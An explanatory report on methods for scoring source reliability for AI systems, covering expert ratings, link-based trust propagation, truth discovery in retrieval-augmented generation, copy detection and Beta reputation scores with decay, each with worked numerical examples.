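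Neither study measured what share of each site's statements was correct. Suppose three sites are right 95%, 90% and 60% of the time, and every rater gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The raters agree perfectly and rank the sites correctly, but they badly underrate the second site. Raters could also share a mistake, since they look for similar signs of good practice and can read each other's verdicts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score they built for 11,520 domains. They estimated the many missing ratings from the existing ones, so the combined score for a site that only one group has assessed rests on little more evidence than that group's rating.

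The most common suspicion about human ratings is political bias. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that right-leaning outlets fail NewsGuard's criteria more often, and cites Lühring and colleagues, who attribute the gap to editorial practices rather than to the raters. That answers the charge that analysts apply the criteria unequally, but not the objection that the criteria themselves are poorly chosen.

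Language models can also rate sources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable, but overrated or underrated some outlets depending on the outlets' political leaning. The models may also have been trained on NewsGuard's verdicts, or on articles about them. If so, their agreement partly repeats NewsGuard's ratings, and a system should not count it as independent evidence.

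### Sources that nobody has rated

NewsGuard works in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. *Friends as Sensors*, a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, found genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the unrated domains that people shared most. An outlet that is popular in its own country can go unrated if the raters don't work there.

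Wikipedia's lists are just as uneven. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) reports that in May 2023 only 12 language editions had a list, and editors were keeping only six up to date. The Persian list had 14 sources. Applying the English list to other languages covers a few international outlets, but not local papers that English-speaking editors have never discussed.

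Small outlets have a similar difficulty even in the countries NewsGuard covers, because it rates sites with large audiences first. A small site can ask for a rating. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) looked at 6.2 million posts with links on the social network and found NewsGuard scores for about 16% of them. That figure shows how often an AI system that reads the open web would find no rating, but it is not a measure of NewsGuard's coverage of news, because many of the other links probably led to something else. Most of the search results in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025), a study of searches on LGBTIQ+ topics, also had no rating. The unrated sites tended to have fewer or weaker links pointing to them, so an agent that looks beyond the most popular results will probably find even fewer rated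 sources.

### Spreading trust along links

TrustRank, which researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo published in 2004 to separate useful pages from spam, passes trust along links from a few hand-checked sites, called *seeds*. It assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to. With the usual setting, a site receives 85% of the trust that others pass to it, and the remaining 15% of all trust goes back to the seeds at every step:

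trust of a site = 0.85 × (trust arriving through links) + 0.15 × (its share of the seeds)

The program repeats this calculation until the numbers stop changing much. Suppose the only seed is the Northgate town council's site, which somebody has checked. The council links to the *Courier* and the public library, the *Courier* links to the library, and the library links back to the council. A pill shop and a coupon site link only to each other.

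| Site | Trust at first | Trust after one planted link |
|---|---|---|
| Council (seed) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Library | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| *Courier* | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Pill shop | 0 | 0.20 |
| Coupon site | 0 | 0.17 |

In the first column, the council sends half of its 0.45 to the *Courier*, which keeps 85% of that, or 0.19. The shop and the coupon site get nothing, because no trusted site links to them. Then somebody posts a link to the pill shop in the *Courier*'s comments. The *Courier* now has two outgoing links, so half of the trust it passes on goes to the shop. The shop and the coupon site send that trust back and forth between them, and the shop ends up with more trust than the library. If the builder gives the comments a separate record with no trust to pass on, the shop's score goes back to zero.

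These scores are shares of a fixed total, so a score of 0.19 does not mean that the *Courier* is right 19% of the time. People also link to pages they disagree with, and a site can be free of spam and still be wrong. An honest site that no trusted site links to gets a zero, just like the pill shop. TrustRank can suggest which unrated sites to check first, but a system needs other evidence before it treats a low score as proof of anything.

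EigenTrust, the method for file-sharing networks, starts from experience instead of links. Each computer counts the good downloads it has had from another and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides each result by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. If computer A has had nine good downloads and one bad one from B, and two good ones from C, the results are 8 and 2, and A's ratings are 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. The system then combines everyone's ratings, giving more weight to raters who themselves have high trust:

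trust of B = the sum, over all raters, of (the rater's trust × its rating of B)

As in TrustRank, the program repeats the calculation until the results stop changing. The method suits AI agents that rate the tools they use, since every agent can contribute evidence. However, C gets a quarter of B's rating because A has used it less, even though C has never supplied a bad file. A computer that has sent A five bad files gets zero, the same as a stranger. Dividing by the total stops one rater from giving unlimited trust, but it discards the amount of evidence, which a reputation system needs to report confidence.

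### Spreading feedback over related documents

Sources can be connected by their content as well as by links and downloads. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present TrustPropRAG, a system that spreads user feedback between documents according to what they contain. If a user reports that an answer was right or wrong, software can trace the answer to the documents it was based on and mark them as reliable or unreliable. A small language model compares documents in pairs and labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or unrelated. The system also connects documents from the same source, on the assumption that they deserve similar trust.

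It then looks for the set of trust scores, each between 0 and 1, with the smallest total penalty. For two documents with scores *a* and *b*, the penalties are:

- (*a* − *b*)² if they support each other, which pulls the scores together;
- (*a* + *b* − 1)² if they contradict each other, which discourages high trust in both;
- (*a* − *y*)² if a user has marked the first document, where *y* is near 1 for reliable and near 0 for unreliable.

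The system multiplies the first two penalties by the model's confidence in the relation, and a setting controls how much feedback counts overall.

Suppose the *Courier* and a council notice both give 3 May for the bridge reopening, while an anonymous post gives a date in April. Let every weight be 1 and a "reliable" mark mean 0.9. If one user marks the *Courier*'s article as reliable, that judgement is enough to rate all three documents, and the best scores are 0.9 for the article, 0.9 for the notice and 0.1 for the post. If another user wrongly marks the post as reliable, the article and the post both score 0.6 and the notice 0.5. The second document in favour of 3 May does not break the tie, because the formula spreads feedback and does not count how many documents agree. If a third user marks the notice as reliable, the article and the notice rise to 0.7 and the post falls to 0.5.

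Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three standard question sets. For half the questions, they added fluent documents that supported a wrong answer. They simulated feedback on 30% of all documents and ranked the documents by a score weighted 60% on trust and 40% on relevance. Factual documents then made up 77% to 96% of the top five, compared with 38% to 57% when the system ranked by relevance alone. The system's answers also contained the correct answer more often than those of the best competing method, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

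A further comparison shows how much of the gain came from spreading the feedback. An ordinary system answered 31% of questions correctly. Applying the feedback only to the documents that had received it raised this to 36%. Spreading it to other documents through links of support and contradiction raised it to 44%, and adding links between documents from the same source raised it to 49%. The last increase is probably inflated, so 44% is a safer guide to what the method could do with real sources. Two of the question sets did not record where documents came from, so the researchers invented sources for them and never assigned factual and misleading documents to the same source, although a real newspaper can publish both.

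Feedback on the first 10% of documents produced most of the improvement, and the system still beat the version without feedback when 40% of the marks were wrong. This is encouraging for a method that depends on ordinary users, although the errors were simulated and did not represent an organised attempt to promote particular documents.

Computing time could be a bigger obstacle on the open web. Finding the best scores took less than half a second, but building the network for the largest collection (1,037 documents) took about 18 minutes, because the model compared every document with every other. At the same speed, a million documents would take more than 30 years. A large system would first need a quick way to find documents about the same question, so that the model compared only those.

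## Estimating reliability by checking sources against each other

Expert ratings, links and user feedback all begin with somebody's judgement of at least a few sources. *Truth discovery* methods can start without any such judgements. They collect many sources' answers to the same questions and provisionally accept the most common answer to each. They then score each source by how often it agreed with the accepted answers, and choose the answers again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores. These two steps repeat, and after a few rounds the answers and scores usually stop changing.

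Checking sources against each other can work even though it looks circular, with the answers depending on the scores and the scores depending on the answers. It works because a question normally has one right answer and many wrong ones. Newspapers that have checked when a bridge reopens will give the same date, while those that guess will mostly give different dates. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy, as long as the sources reached their answers independently.

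### From patient records to web pages

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked on patient records, where observers can record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. They estimated a table of error rates for each observer, such as how often a doctor writes "severe" for a mild condition and "mild" for a severe one. The calculation alternates between using the current error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each patient and using those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

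A table holds more information than a single score. If a doctor often calls mild cases severe but never the reverse, a rating of "mild" from that doctor is strong evidence that the case is mild, even if the doctor's overall accuracy is poor. According to the guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, the model is fairly easy to extend to cases where some raters have not rated every item, which is normal on the web.

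TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, applied the idea to websites that contradict each other. It calculates the probability that at least one of the sites supporting an answer is right. If two sites that are each 80% reliable support an answer, the result is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But the calculation ignores sites that support a different answer. If two equally reliable sites do so, their answer also gets 0.96, even though the two answers cannot both be true. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) explains that TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence by applying the same discount to every site. TruthFinder also lets similar answers support each other, which helps when two sites spell an author's name slightly differently.

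*Knowledge-Based Trust*, the Google study that scored websites by their facts, used a model that does take opposing votes into account. If a source has accuracy *A* and a question has *n* possible false answers, the model assumes that:

- the source gives the true answer with probability *A*;
- it gives each particular false answer with probability (1 − *A*) / *n*.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on evidence, then turns all the sources' answers into a probability for each possible answer. The two rival answers above would each get slightly less than 0.5. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave.

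The study's main addition was to separate a website's mistakes from those of the software that read it. Google used 16 programs to extract facts from pages, and the programs' errors were far more common than errors on the pages. In the study's example, five programs read eight pages. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Some programs misread the pages, so the five together produce 12 extractions for each nationality, and a simple count ends in a tie. However, three of the programs mostly agree, so the model can attribute many of the mistaken "Kenya" extractions to the other two. On Google's data, estimating the two kinds of error separately reduced the average squared error in judging facts from 0.131 to 0.105.

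Google had no list of sites known to be reliable to compare its scores with, so the researchers took 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a site about Hindi films repeatedly stating that a film was in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a link-based PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. These results are good evidence that a high score is a useful sign of reliability. However, the researchers hand-checked only high-scoring sites, so the results don't show how many reliable sites received low scores.

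### How RA-RAG scores sources and answers questions

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies truth discovery to systems that answer from retrieved documents. Its system, RA-RAG, adapts a voting method for combining data labels from online workers, which Li and Yu (2014) presented in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*.

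RA-RAG scores its sources before any user asks a question. It needs test questions but not their answers, and a language model can write the questions from the sources' documents.

1. Give every source *i* the same weight, *v*ᵢ = 1.
2. For each question, fetch the best-matching documents from each source separately. A language model answers from one source's documents at a time, or replies "I don't know".
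3. Use a second model to check that the documents support the answer, and replace the answer with "I don't know" if they do not. Group together answers that mean the same thing.
4. Choose an answer to each question by weighted majority voting:
 chosen answer = the answer with the largest sum of *v*ᵢ over the sources that gave it
5. Estimate each source's reliability:
 *w*ᵢ = (questions on which source *i* gave the chosen answer) / (questions that source *i* answered)
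6. Compute new weights, *v*ᵢ = *N* × *w*ᵢ − 1, and return to step 4. Stop when the weights settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

The last formula gives zero weight to a source that does only as well as chance. If there are *N* possible answers, a source that picks at random is right 1/*N* of the time, and *N* × 1/*N* − 1 = 0. A source that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

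Using the number of sources for *N* assumes that each source might give a different answer, which makes little sense for a large collection. With nine sources, a source with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1, and one with a reliability of 0.1 gets −0.1, which removes nearly all its influence. With 1,000 sources, the weights are 899 and 99, so ten bad sources can outvote a good one. Hwang and colleagues mention that *N* can be kept to a manageable size, and a builder with many sources should probably do so.

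The check in step 3 is meant to reject answers that a model gives from memory. When Hwang and colleagues gave the small model Llama 3 8B irrelevant documents, it still answered 26% of the questions in one set correctly. Without the check, the source would have received credit for those answers. The check reduced the share to 4%. It also rejected a few good answers, so the share of correct answers when the documents were accurate fell from 96% to 94%. Like Google's model, the check keeps the reader's behaviour from affecting the source's record.

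Once the weights are ready, RA-RAG answers a user's question by going through the sources from the highest weight down. It skips any that have nothing relevant and stops when it has answers from a set number of sources, four in the main tests. It then chooses the reply by a weighted vote among those answers.

An invented example shows how the scoring works. Sources A, B, C, D and E face five questions:

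| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2, 3 and 4 | right | right | right | false | false |
| 5 | right | no answer | no answer | false | false |

D and E always give the same false answer. With equal votes, the right answer wins on questions 1 to 4, but on question 5 it loses by one vote to two. The system then computes the first set of scores:

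| Source | Agreement after first vote | New weight | Agreement after second vote | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 (0.8) | 3 | 5 of 5 (1.0) | 4 |
| B and C | 4 of 4 (1.0) | 4 | 4 of 4 (1.0) | 4 |
| D and E | 2 of 5 (0.4) | 1 | 1 of 5 (0.2) | 0 |

In the second vote on question 5, A's weight of 3 exceeds D and E's combined weight of 2, so the system now has all five answers right. It has also found each source's true share of correct answers. D and E end up with no weight.

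After the first vote, A scored lower than B and C only because it had answered a hard question that they didn't answer. The formula also doesn't account for how many questions a source answered, so a source that answered only one and agreed with the majority would score a perfect 1.0.

### Tests on simulated and real sources

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources. They took 1,600 questions from each of three standard sets, using 200 to estimate reliability and 1,400 for the test. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The documents were either paraphrased Wikipedia passages or invented passages supporting a wrong answer, in proportions set by the source's assigned reliability.

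One test used nine sources, some 90% reliable and the rest 10%. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly on one of the three sets.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

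When almost all the sources were good, weighting made no difference. With seven bad sources out of nine, RA-RAG did as well as a system that knew every source's true reliability. Voting could still identify the two good sources because each bad source picked at random from nine false answers that the researchers had written for each question. On average, the right answer got about 1.5 votes and each false answer only about 0.4. If the seven bad sources had all chosen the same false answer, it would have received about 3.8 votes and won. So the test shows that the method copes with many bad sources, provided they make different mistakes.

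In the 1,000-source test, asking every source would take 1,000 calls to the language model per question, at about 10 cents. By stopping after four useful answers, RA-RAG made 8.7 calls on average and cost less than a tenth of a cent, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%. RA-RAG skips sources with nothing relevant. When it instead consulted the four highest-scoring sources whether or not they covered the subject, accuracy was 68.9%. Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took almost 15 hours on one graphics processor, nearly all of it spent generating answers. The repeated voting took less than 0.2 seconds.

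These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably misread fewer documents, but they may not be much better at deciding which sources to rely on. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models were better at judging whether claims were true, but not at considering who had made them. When models were asked to rate sources, their ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with established reliability ratings. But how much a claim changed a model's estimate of the truth had almost no correlation with the rating of its source (0.09). This is a good reason to calculate the weights outside the model, as RA-RAG does.

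Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources: two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. For the politicians, they used claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. For the X account, they used posts from the first two weeks of January 2025, which they checked by hand. RA-RAG turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google News and compared what the results said.

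| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, and a source's score can be more accurate than the judgements behind it. RA-RAG misjudged about a fifth of the X account's posts, but its mistakes went in both directions and partly cancelled out. A score off by 0.08 is still useful for choosing between sources, but misjudging a fifth of the posts would be a serious problem for anyone asking about one of them.

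RA-RAG will probably do worse elsewhere, for two reasons. Journalists had written a great deal about the politicians' claims, and the search probably returned some fact-checks of the same statements, which would have given RA-RAG some of the answers. The "actual" figures also cover only the claims that PolitiFact chose to check. Fact-checkers tend to pick statements that sound doubtful, so a politician with a score of 0.165 may tell the truth in more than one statement out of six.

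Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that they have only one wrong answer, so sources that are wrong always agree with each other. A question such as "When does the bridge reopen?" has many possible wrong answers, so sources that are wrong are less likely to agree. A builder who can choose the test questions should prefer this kind.

### When several sources copy one

Adding two more copies of D, called F and G, to the five sources in the example gives the false answer a majority of four votes to three on questions 2 to 4 and four to one on question 5. A therefore agrees with the chosen answer on only one question in five and scores 0.20. B and C score 0.25, while D, E, F and G all score 1.00.

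Reweighting makes this worse. With seven sources, A's new weight is 0.4, B and C get 0.75 each, and each of the other four gets 6. The wrong answer to question 2 wins the next vote 24 to 1.9, and no later round can reverse it. A ends up with the lowest score even though it answered every question correctly. Because the weights have settled, the builder can't tell from the output that the run has failed.

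Sources can repeat the same error without anyone intending it. Local stations republish a national broadcaster's story, and online shops load the same supplier's catalogue, so an error in the original appears in all the copies. A system with information about the copying can merge the records, but often it has only the sources' answers.

Dong and colleagues proposed looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate sources will agree on many true answers without ever having seen each other, but they seldom make the same unusual error. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this to a teacher checking a multiple-choice test for cheating. Written as odds, the formula for two sources is:

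odds of copying = starting odds × *T*^(shared true answers) × *F*^(shared false answers) × (1 − *c*)^(different answers)

where *T* = 1 − *c* + *c* / (1 − *ε*) and *F* = 1 − *c* + *c* × *n* / *ε*. Here *c* is the share of its answers that a copier takes from the other source, *ε* is the usual error rate, and *n* is the number of possible false answers.

Suppose that *c* is 0.8, *ε* is 0.2, *n* is 10, and any two sources have a 20% chance of being connected before the system looks at their answers. Each shared true answer then multiplies the odds by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40, and each differing answer divides them by 5. A and B share four true answers, which raises the probability of copying from 20% to 34%. A single shared false answer would instead raise it from 20% to 91%. D and E share four false answers, so copying is practically certain.

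The system still gives a copier's votes some weight, because the copier may have found some answers itself. It counts one source in full and reduces each additional vote according to the probability that it is a copy. D, E, F and G together now count for about 1.25 votes instead of four. A, B and C count for about 2.3, so they win on questions 2 to 4. On question 5, A's single vote still loses narrowly to 1.25. Dong and colleagues therefore also weight votes by accuracy. A has now agreed with four of the five chosen answers and D with only two, so A wins the next round.

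These figures assume the system already knows which answers are false. If it relied on the first simple vote, it would accept D's answers as true, find that A, B and C shared three "false" ones, and discount the honest sources. Dong and colleagues avoid this by estimating the probability of copying before the first vote, allowing for either answer to be true. They then update the answers, the accuracy scores and the probabilities of copying in turn.

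In their own small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy a third. Simple voting gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Detecting the copying corrects two of these errors, and weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the third. The final accuracy estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, while the true figures are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. TruthFinder, with its fixed discount, accepts every answer from the source that the other two copied.

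A larger test used real listings from 877 online bookstores to find each book's authors. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 71% |
| Accuracy weights only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Copy detection and accuracy weights | 87% |
| The same, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

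Copy detection helped more than accuracy weights did, and the two worked best together. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, accuracy weights without copy detection did worse than equal votes, as in the example with F and G.

The system identified 508 of the 2,916 pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common as likely to be connected. Dong and colleagues had no independent record of who had copied from whom, so the improvement in the author lists is only indirect evidence that the system was right. When they held a vote among just the ten stores that seemed to have the most copiers, only 58% of the author lists were correct, which suggests that being copied often is not a sign of quality.

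### What copy detection misses

Copying is easy to miss when it is partial or slow. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a site that copies its national politics coverage but does its own local reporting, and a copier that updates so rarely that its answers no longer match the original. It is also hard to tell from a single set of answers which source copied the other. One clue is a sharp difference between a source's accuracy on the shared material and its accuracy on the rest, which suggests that it probably copied the shared part.

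Copy detection can also mistake independent sources for copiers, because unconnected websites will repeat the same myth if many people believe it. Dong and colleagues offer a version of their method that treats a common false answer as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one. When two sources are equally likely to be copiers, the order in which the program counts them can change from run to run. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), a comparison of several methods, prevents this by sorting the sources by name.

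Later methods look for more complicated connections between sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes chains of copying, groups that copy from one hidden source, and correlations that involve no copying. On Twitter, researchers could use records of who followed and reposted whom, so they did not have to infer the connections from the answers. Where such records exist, they seem much better to use, because they don't depend on knowing which answers are false.

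AI systems add a new kind of correlation. Two agents built on the same language model may make the same mistake without communicating, so their agreement is little more evidence than one agent's answer. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies truth discovery to agents and allows for this kind of dependence. A builder could start by recording which model each agent uses and treating agents with the same model as partly dependent before they have made any mistakes. Groups that disguise their connection are harder to handle.

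Copy detection is also difficult at large scale. The bookstore test compared sources in pairs, and a million sources make about 500 billion pairs. In 2015 the Google researchers wrote that copy detection was not yet ready for billions of web sources, and they calculated their own scores without it. Looking for copies only among the sources that answer a particular question is more practical.

### Specialist topics and breaking news

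Cross-checking needs several independent sources on the same question. If only two sites cover a rare disease and they disagree, giving each one an equal vote produces a tie, and in a data void there is nothing to compare. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes RA-RAG hard to apply to specialist topics.

Reliability varies between fields, as *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, so scores from other subjects are not a dependable way to break the tie. If a dozen general health sites repeat old advice on the rare disease, they will outvote the specialist clinic that has updated its page, and the clinic's score will fall.

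Some specialist questions also have more than one correct answer. If a disease has three approved treatments and three sites each name a different one, all three sites are correct, but RA-RAG's voting rule would choose one treatment and mark the other two sites wrong. The 2026 study treats such questions separately from those with a single answer, and a builder should do the same, or at least keep them out of the test set.

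Breaking news has few sources at first, and most of them may depend on the same early report. In August 2008 thousands of corporate clients received an obituary of Steve Jobs, who was alive, before its publisher withdrew it. Any site that repeated it before the withdrawal would have seemed to confirm it. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues make the same point about crises, when very few observers can report what is happening. The X account in the RA-RAG test had the lowest share of correctly judged claims, and Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of other sources on recent events.

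A source that is first with a true story has the opposite problem. Suppose the Northgate council moves a public meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and the *Courier* reports the change an hour before anyone else. A system that scored sources during that hour would lower the *Courier*'s score because it disagreed with every other site. The simplest remedy is to use the reports immediately but wait until Thursday before scoring any source. The system should also compare each report with what was true on the day it appeared, or it will penalise old articles for facts that changed later.

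AI agents that share a memory have to decide whether to accept a new entry as soon as another agent writes it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that truth discovery does not suit this task, because it recalculates all the answers and scores together. A system can run that calculation overnight and use the stored scores during the day, but those scores won't reflect any change in a source since the last run, such as a hacked account.

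For specialist subjects, the most promising addition is a small set of answers verified by experts. Fifty such answers about the rare disease give the voting a much better starting point than weighting every source equally. In Google's study, starting from known facts roughly halved the average squared error. Those facts came from Freebase, a public database that also supplied most of the answers for the test, so the true benefit is probably smaller. But even a few verified answers can stop a large group of copies from winning the first vote, and later rounds can then build on those answers to help settle questions the experts never looked at.

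## Computing a score and updating it over time

Expert ratings, user feedback and cross-checking all produce a list of times a source was right or wrong. The system's builder must then choose a formula that turns the list into a score, and decide how much old entries should count as new ones arrive.

### From counts to a Beta score

The obvious score, the share of checks that a source passed, works badly when there are few checks. A source that passed its only check would score 1.0 and rank above a source that passed 99 out of 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by treating the source's reliability as an unknown number *p* between 0 and 1 and working out how plausible each value of *p* is.

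If a source is right with probability *p* each time, the probability of a record with *r* right answers and *s* wrong ones is proportional to

*p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*

Before any checks, the method treats all values of *p* as equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, their plausibility after the checks is then proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution, with parameters α = *r* + 1 and β = *s* + 1. The score is its average:

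score = α / (α + β) = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Every source starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, so an unknown source scores 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. The *Northgate Courier*, with 18 correct statements out of 20, scores 19/22, which is the 0.86 used in the earlier examples. The source with one correct statement out of one now scores 0.67, and the one with 99 out of 100 scores 0.98.

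The width of the curve shows how much the score could be off. A source with 180 correct statements out of 200 scores 0.90, only slightly above the *Courier*, but the standard deviation of its curve is 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the *Courier*. Where trusting a bad source would be costly, a system can use the low end of the plausible range instead of the average. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does this for high-stakes decisions in CRT, its program for settling contradictions between agents' notes. CRT uses the Wilson lower bound:

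lower bound = [*f* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *f* is the share of checks passed, *n* is the number of checks, and *z* = 1.96 gives the bottom of a 95% range. The *Courier* gets 0.70, the source with 180 out of 200 gets 0.85, and a source with one correct statement out of one gets 0.21. This cautious score penalizes new sources because it treats a lack of evidence almost like a bad record.

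Both formulas assume that the checks are independent. If all twenty of the *Courier*'s statements came from one council press release, checking them all would provide little more evidence than checking one, and the system would treat the score as far more certain than it is.

### Adding weights, decay and shrinkage

The counts *r* and *s* don't have to be whole numbers, so some observations can carry more weight than others. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of expensive transactions. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales beforehand. If the honest sales were cheap, weighting by value would have made those ratings count for little against a sale of that size.

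Feedback can also count for more when the rater has a good record. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a good rating from someone with five good marks and no bad ones counts as 0.63 of an observation, while a rating from someone with no marks counts as zero.

Cairn, the shared rating service that Chard and colleagues built for AI agents, adds weights, decay and shrinkage to the Beta score. Each rating has a value *x* from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight *w* of up to 1. The rater chooses the weight from written guidelines, which suggest 1.0 after using a tool and 0.5 after only inspecting it. Each rating then updates the two parameters:

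α ← α + *w* × *x*
β ← β + *w* × (1 − *x*)

Before adding a rating, Cairn reduces the weight of the older evidence. If *t* days have passed since the last update and the half-life is *h* days, the calculation is:

α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)
β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With no new ratings, α and β drift back to 1 and the source becomes unknown again. Jøsang and Ismail's version instead multiplies the old counts by a fixed factor whenever new feedback arrives. This suits sources that are rated regularly, but a source that nobody rates would keep its score forever, and a tool with a thousand ratings a day and a factor of 0.9 would lose nearly all of its earlier record within an hour. Measuring decay in days avoids both problems. Cairn recalculates the decay each time an agent looks up a score, so an agent that relies on a saved copy may have an outdated score.

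The last step is shrinkage. Cairn measures how much evidence remains, turns that into a confidence value, and uses the confidence to pull the score towards 0.5:

mean = α / (α + β)
evidence *n* = (α − 1) + (β − 1)
confidence *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3)
final score = *c* × mean + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

Suppose an unknown source receives one fully negative rating with full weight. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, which gives a mean of 1/3. The evidence is 1, so the confidence is 1/4. The final score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458. A single hostile or friendly rater can therefore move an unknown source's score only slightly in either direction.

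This procedure pulls the score towards 0.5 twice, because the Beta formula already includes two imaginary answers. If all of the *Courier*'s checks were fresh, its mean would be 0.86 and its final score only 0.82, although it was right 90% of the time. The double pull does no harm when an agent is choosing between sources with similar amounts of evidence. An agent that wants to know how often the *Courier* is right should use the mean and look at the confidence separately.

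When an agent asks Cairn to recommend something, the service leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3. One fresh rating gives a confidence of 0.25, which is too low, and two give 0.40. An agent that asks about a particular source always gets that source's score and confidence.

### Choosing a half-life

Suppose a source publishes one checkable report a day. It is right for 40 days, then changes hands and is wrong every day. The table shows the Beta score before the change, how many false reports lower it to 0.5, and how Cairn's confidence value changes if the source instead goes unseen for nine days after the first 40.

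| Half-life | Score after 40 correct reports | Score reaches 0.5 on | Confidence after nine days unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0.98 | 40th false report | 0.93 |
| 30 days | 0.96 | 21st false report | 0.88 |
| 3 days | 0.85 | 3rd false report | 0.17 |

Without decay, a source that turns dishonest keeps a score above neutral for as long as it was honest, and it can mislead people throughout that time. With a three-day half-life, the score drops to neutral in three days, but the evidence of good behavior also fades. After nine days (three half-lives) without new evidence, only an eighth of the evidence is left. Confidence has fallen from 0.62 to 0.17, so Cairn would stop recommending a source that has never made a mistake.

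Sources with infrequent checks do even worse. If a system checks a source once a week and uses a three-day half-life, the confidence never rises above 0.29, so the source can't reach Cairn's recommendations however long it stays accurate. Even a source with a perfect rating every day never gets a final score above 0.72, though with a perfect rating every hour it would reach 0.98. A short half-life also makes the score fall further after an honest mistake. One false report after the 40 correct ones lowers the Beta score from 0.98 to 0.95 without decay, but from 0.85 to 0.71 with the three-day half-life.

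Three days therefore seems reasonable for a busy online tool, which may receive hundreds of ratings a day and can break overnight. For a newspaper, a month or more is a better starting point. CRT uses 30 days for the agents it scores.

In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) examined when decay helps by comparing the Beta score with a model of a source that switches between hidden states, such as normal and faulty. In their main example, the source had four states, in which it succeeded 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Using no decay worked best if the source never changed state. It also worked best if the source changed state more often than not, because the long-run average then predicted its next result better than its recent behaviour did. Decay helped when the source changed state occasionally and stayed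 in the new state for a while, as would probably happen if a source were sold or its account were hacked.

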